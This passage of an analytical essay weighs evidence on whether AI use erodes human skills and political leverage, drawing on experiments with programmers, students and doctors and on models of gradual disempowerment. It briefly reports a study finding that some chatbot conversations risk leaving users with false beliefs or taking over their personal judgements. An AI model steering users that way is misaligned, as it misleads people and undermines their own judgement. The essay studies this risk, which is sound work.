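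The programmers with AI scored about 4 points lower out of 27. They were not significantly faster on average, though they all finished both tasks and four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. Finding errors is also the skill people most need to check AI's work.

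Results within the AI group varied widely. Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the AI | Number of people | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let it take over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
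| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Got the code first, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who scored better may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. But the results suggest that what matters is whether people still do some of the thinking.

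The experiment also fits rational ignorance better than its results might suggest. Participants received a flat $150 and instructions to finish as fast as possible, so they had no financial reason to learn anything about Trio. Most of those who let the AI do the work could presumably have learned more. A version with a bonus for quiz scores would show how much of the gap came from a lack of motivation. It would also help to know whether the programmers who learned less would find the next set of tools harder to learn, because only then would their ignorance have turned into inability.

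Other experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) collects many of them. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students, a chatbot that gave answers improved performance on maths exercises by 48 percent, but the students did 17 percent worse than a group without AI in a later exam they took alone. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice performance by 127 percent and left no detectable deficit in the exam. Barcaui tested 120 people 45 days after they had studied, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied without one.

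Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in an experiment with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised their scores on a later test without AI, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to write text lost their gains once they no longer had access. Fan concludes that nobody has yet shown that AI is eroding skills across a whole population. Companies can see how millions of people use their assistants but not what these people can do alone, and the experiments that measure people's unaided ability are small.

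Studies of doctors come closer to testing whether people lose a skill they already have. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for growths such as adenomas, which can become cancer, and software can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the following three months, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without the software.

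That is a large fall for people with so much experience. But Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so differences in the patients or the time of year may explain part of the fall.

A larger Norwegian study did not find the same thing. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using the software. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

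| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found neither lasting improvement nor loss of skill in either group. But their results are compatible with a fall to about 23 percent among the experienced doctors, so the Polish and Norwegian findings are less contradictory than they look. AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with such software later performed better, but the study included only six doctors.

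Losing a skill doesn't always matter. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. It argues that losing a skill disempowers someone only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. By this standard, a resident who forgets how to calculate a risk score loses nothing important unless she can also no longer tell whether the score treats people like her unfairly.

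Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of such harm in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. They found that fewer than one in 1,000 carried a severe risk that the user would come away with false beliefs, or hand over judgements and personal decisions that ought to reflect their own values. People who submitted feedback rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favourably than average. If people like being told what to think or do, giving them more time to work things out for themselves may not be enough. The study measured only the potential for harm in single conversations, so it can't show whether people lose abilities over the years.

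These studies support the idea that people learn less when AI does their thinking for them, at least over short periods. The evidence that experts lose skills they already have is weaker. None of the studies shows that people lose the ability to learn again once they have a good reason and enough time.

### When understanding is not enough

An informed public may still be powerless. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have long depended on their citizens for taxes, work and military service, and that this dependence is one reason states built schools and extended political rights. Even dictators need soldiers and police who will follow orders. If AI provides the state's income, runs its offices and does its policing, citizens lose much of what they could threaten to withhold.

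Suppose a government has revenue of £100 billion a year, of which £70 billion depends on citizens' work. The citizens demand a reform that would cost £5 billion. If 10 percent of them go on strike for a year, the government loses £7 billion, so it would do better to give in. After automation, only £10 billion depends on their work, and the same strike costs the government £1 billion. A campaign that explained the issue perfectly and doubled the number of strikers would raise the loss to £2 billion. Half the workforce would have to strike for the loss to reach the £5 billion cost of the reform.

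Real governments care about more than revenue, and a strike is only one way to influence them. But the example shows why teaching people about a system might achieve less and less. Robodebt continued for almost three years after the public had understood its flaw, even though the Australian government still needed its taxpayers.

The main historical evidence comes from "rentier states", countries that live on oil and similar income. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on these states, whose governments depend less on taxes and can use their wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. The evidence supports the argument only up to a point, because Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive a new source of income, but Norway, unlike a fully automated state, still taxes its citizens and needs them to work.

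Paying everyone an income from AI's profits would protect people from poverty without restoring their influence. The government would then support its citizens instead of the other way round, and could threaten to stop the payments. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people would depend even more on a government that had less reason to listen to them.

A loss of influence could also cause ignorance. If elected politicians decide less because AI systems do most of the governing, voters gain less from choosing the better side, so they have less reason to learn about politics. A survey finding that people in highly automated states know little about their governments would not by itself show that ignorance had cost them their influence, because they might have stopped paying attention after losing it.

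This is a strong objection to treating ignorance as the main problem, but understanding still matters because people have to notice that they are losing leverage while they still have enough to act. A public that could have won a reform with a 10 percent strike gains little by discovering the problem after automation.

### Sahoo's loss of capacity

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that the problem is more than governments paying attention to the wrong things. In his account of a future with AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, AI systems that select information to hold people's attention keep pushing visible crises to the top of the agenda. Governments respond by spending less on preventing slower problems and letting AI make more decisions, because human discussion looks slow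 and expensive. The officials who could have questioned those decisions leave or lose their skills, and the AI keeps operating on values that people set many years earlier. By then, telling officials to pay more attention would not help, because they could no longer do the work.

He expresses the loss of human capacity, C, in an equation:

C next year = C this year × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09)

D is the share of decisions that governments delegate to AI, and the final 0.09 applies only in years when people don't use their capacity. If governments delegate every decision and people don't use their capacity, that capacity falls by 17 percent a year and halves in just under four years.

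In Sahoo's simulation, governments without safeguards pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Standard safeguards, such as registers that let people challenge decisions, delay this to 25 to 35 years. When he changes the assumed rates of decline, the estimate without safeguards ranges from 8 to 50 years.

He says the outcome is the same for all these rates, but the equation contains nothing that can raise C, such as training or hiring, so capacity can only stay the same or fall. The decline is an assumption, and the simulation mostly shows how quickly it happens if the assumption is true.

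Sahoo also looks for support in US federal spending. By his classification, inflation-adjusted spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover when the economy did. He puts prevention at about 86 percent of all federal spending in 2007, but that can't be right because the government spent well over $2 trillion that year. Even if the dollar figures are correct, a smaller budget doesn't show that officials became less capable or that AI played any part. He acknowledges that he studied only one country and that his rates of decline are very uncertain.

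His account is still useful for describing how ignorance might become inability. It implies that people have to be paid to keep watch from early on, even when nothing seems wrong. His remedies fit this. He would give institutions that work on prevention protected budgets, and would require people to discuss some important decisions themselves even if AI could decide faster. The delay would be meant to keep people in practice, which is a different reason for going slowly than giving a claimant more time to read.

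### Will people resist?

All these accounts may underestimate how people react. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios, companies that use AI grow richer, gain political influence and use that influence to spread AI further. Jedlička argues that people also organise against changes that hurt them, which can slow or redirect a technology. He mentions the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who demanded protection from AI in 2023. Many workers threatened by AI are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than earlier workers.

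Such resistance doesn't require much understanding. Jedlička compares it to a bank run, where customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. In the same way, workers who blame AI for the loss of their jobs may turn against it even if the real cause was bad management. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect a turning point in AI. This change could happen before the AI arrives, and could even prevent its arrival.

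He also doubts that every country will follow the same path. The European Union has stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over companies and public debate. One country's mistake might then serve as a warning to others. Kulveit and colleagues reply that countries that hold back may fall behind those that don't.

Jedlička's criticism is a convincing argument against a smooth and uniform decline, but it is less convincing as reassurance, which he doesn't claim it is. He acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts them. By then AI might be helping the police to predict and suppress protests, a danger that Kulveit and colleagues discuss. People who revolt without understanding a system may also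 destroy something useful or accept a concession that changes nothing. For example, residents angry about the scoring system might force the city to dismiss its software supplier, only for the city to buy a similar program from another company.

### Different answers for different times

The best explanation depends on who is trying to understand and on how far automation has gone.

| | Citizen | Public | Specialists |
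|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in use now | Unawareness and secrecy; rational ignorance among people with little at stake | Secrecy, and too few people with paid time to investigate | Too little time for most systems; partial inability for the largest AI models |
| The next few years | Rational ignorance, with more people unable to learn before a deadline | Fewer people with the skills to investigate | More work to check, and fewer chances to practise |
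| A largely automated state | Inability and little leverage | Little leverage, even with good information | Inability, unless developers have kept the systems readable |

The top row is based on real cases, while the bottom row is mostly reasoning about a state that doesn't exist. The entries about lost skills are the least certain in the middle row, because the studies of programmers, students and doctors are small and their results conflict. Better tools for interpreting AI models could improve the specialists' position in the last two rows.

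No single explanation in the table fits the whole worry. Rational ignorance and unawareness best explain why people might not object in the early stages. Inability is most serious when it affects specialists, because everyone else relies on them. In the final stage, a lack of leverage would matter more than any of these, since even a specialist who understood everything would need someone in power to listen.

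These explanations predict different things, and researchers could look for some of them already.

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Rational ignorance | Officials learn to predict an AI system's mistakes when they get paid time to study it, but not otherwise |
| Inability | Well-paid specialists with full access and many months still can't predict its serious mistakes |
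| Unawareness | A short notice is enough to make people study a system and object to it, without pay |
| Ignorance turning into inability | After years of relying on AI, people need much longer to learn an unfamiliar system alone than similar people who did without it, even for high pay |
| Loss of leverage | As governments come to depend less on people's work, they ignore well-informed publics more often |
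| Resistance | Protests limit the use of AI even in places where people know no more about it than elsewhere |

The test for lost skills could begin now. A large employer could give AI assistance to randomly chosen offices, then after two years ask staff in every office to learn a new system without it, with a large bonus for success. If the staff who had used AI needed only a few extra days to catch up, paying people to learn later would still work. If they needed months, or never caught up, waiting until people have a reason to learn would be a serious mistake. The argument about leverage is much harder to test, because no state has yet automated enough of its work, and oil-rich countries differ from an automated state in too many ways for evidence from them to settle it.
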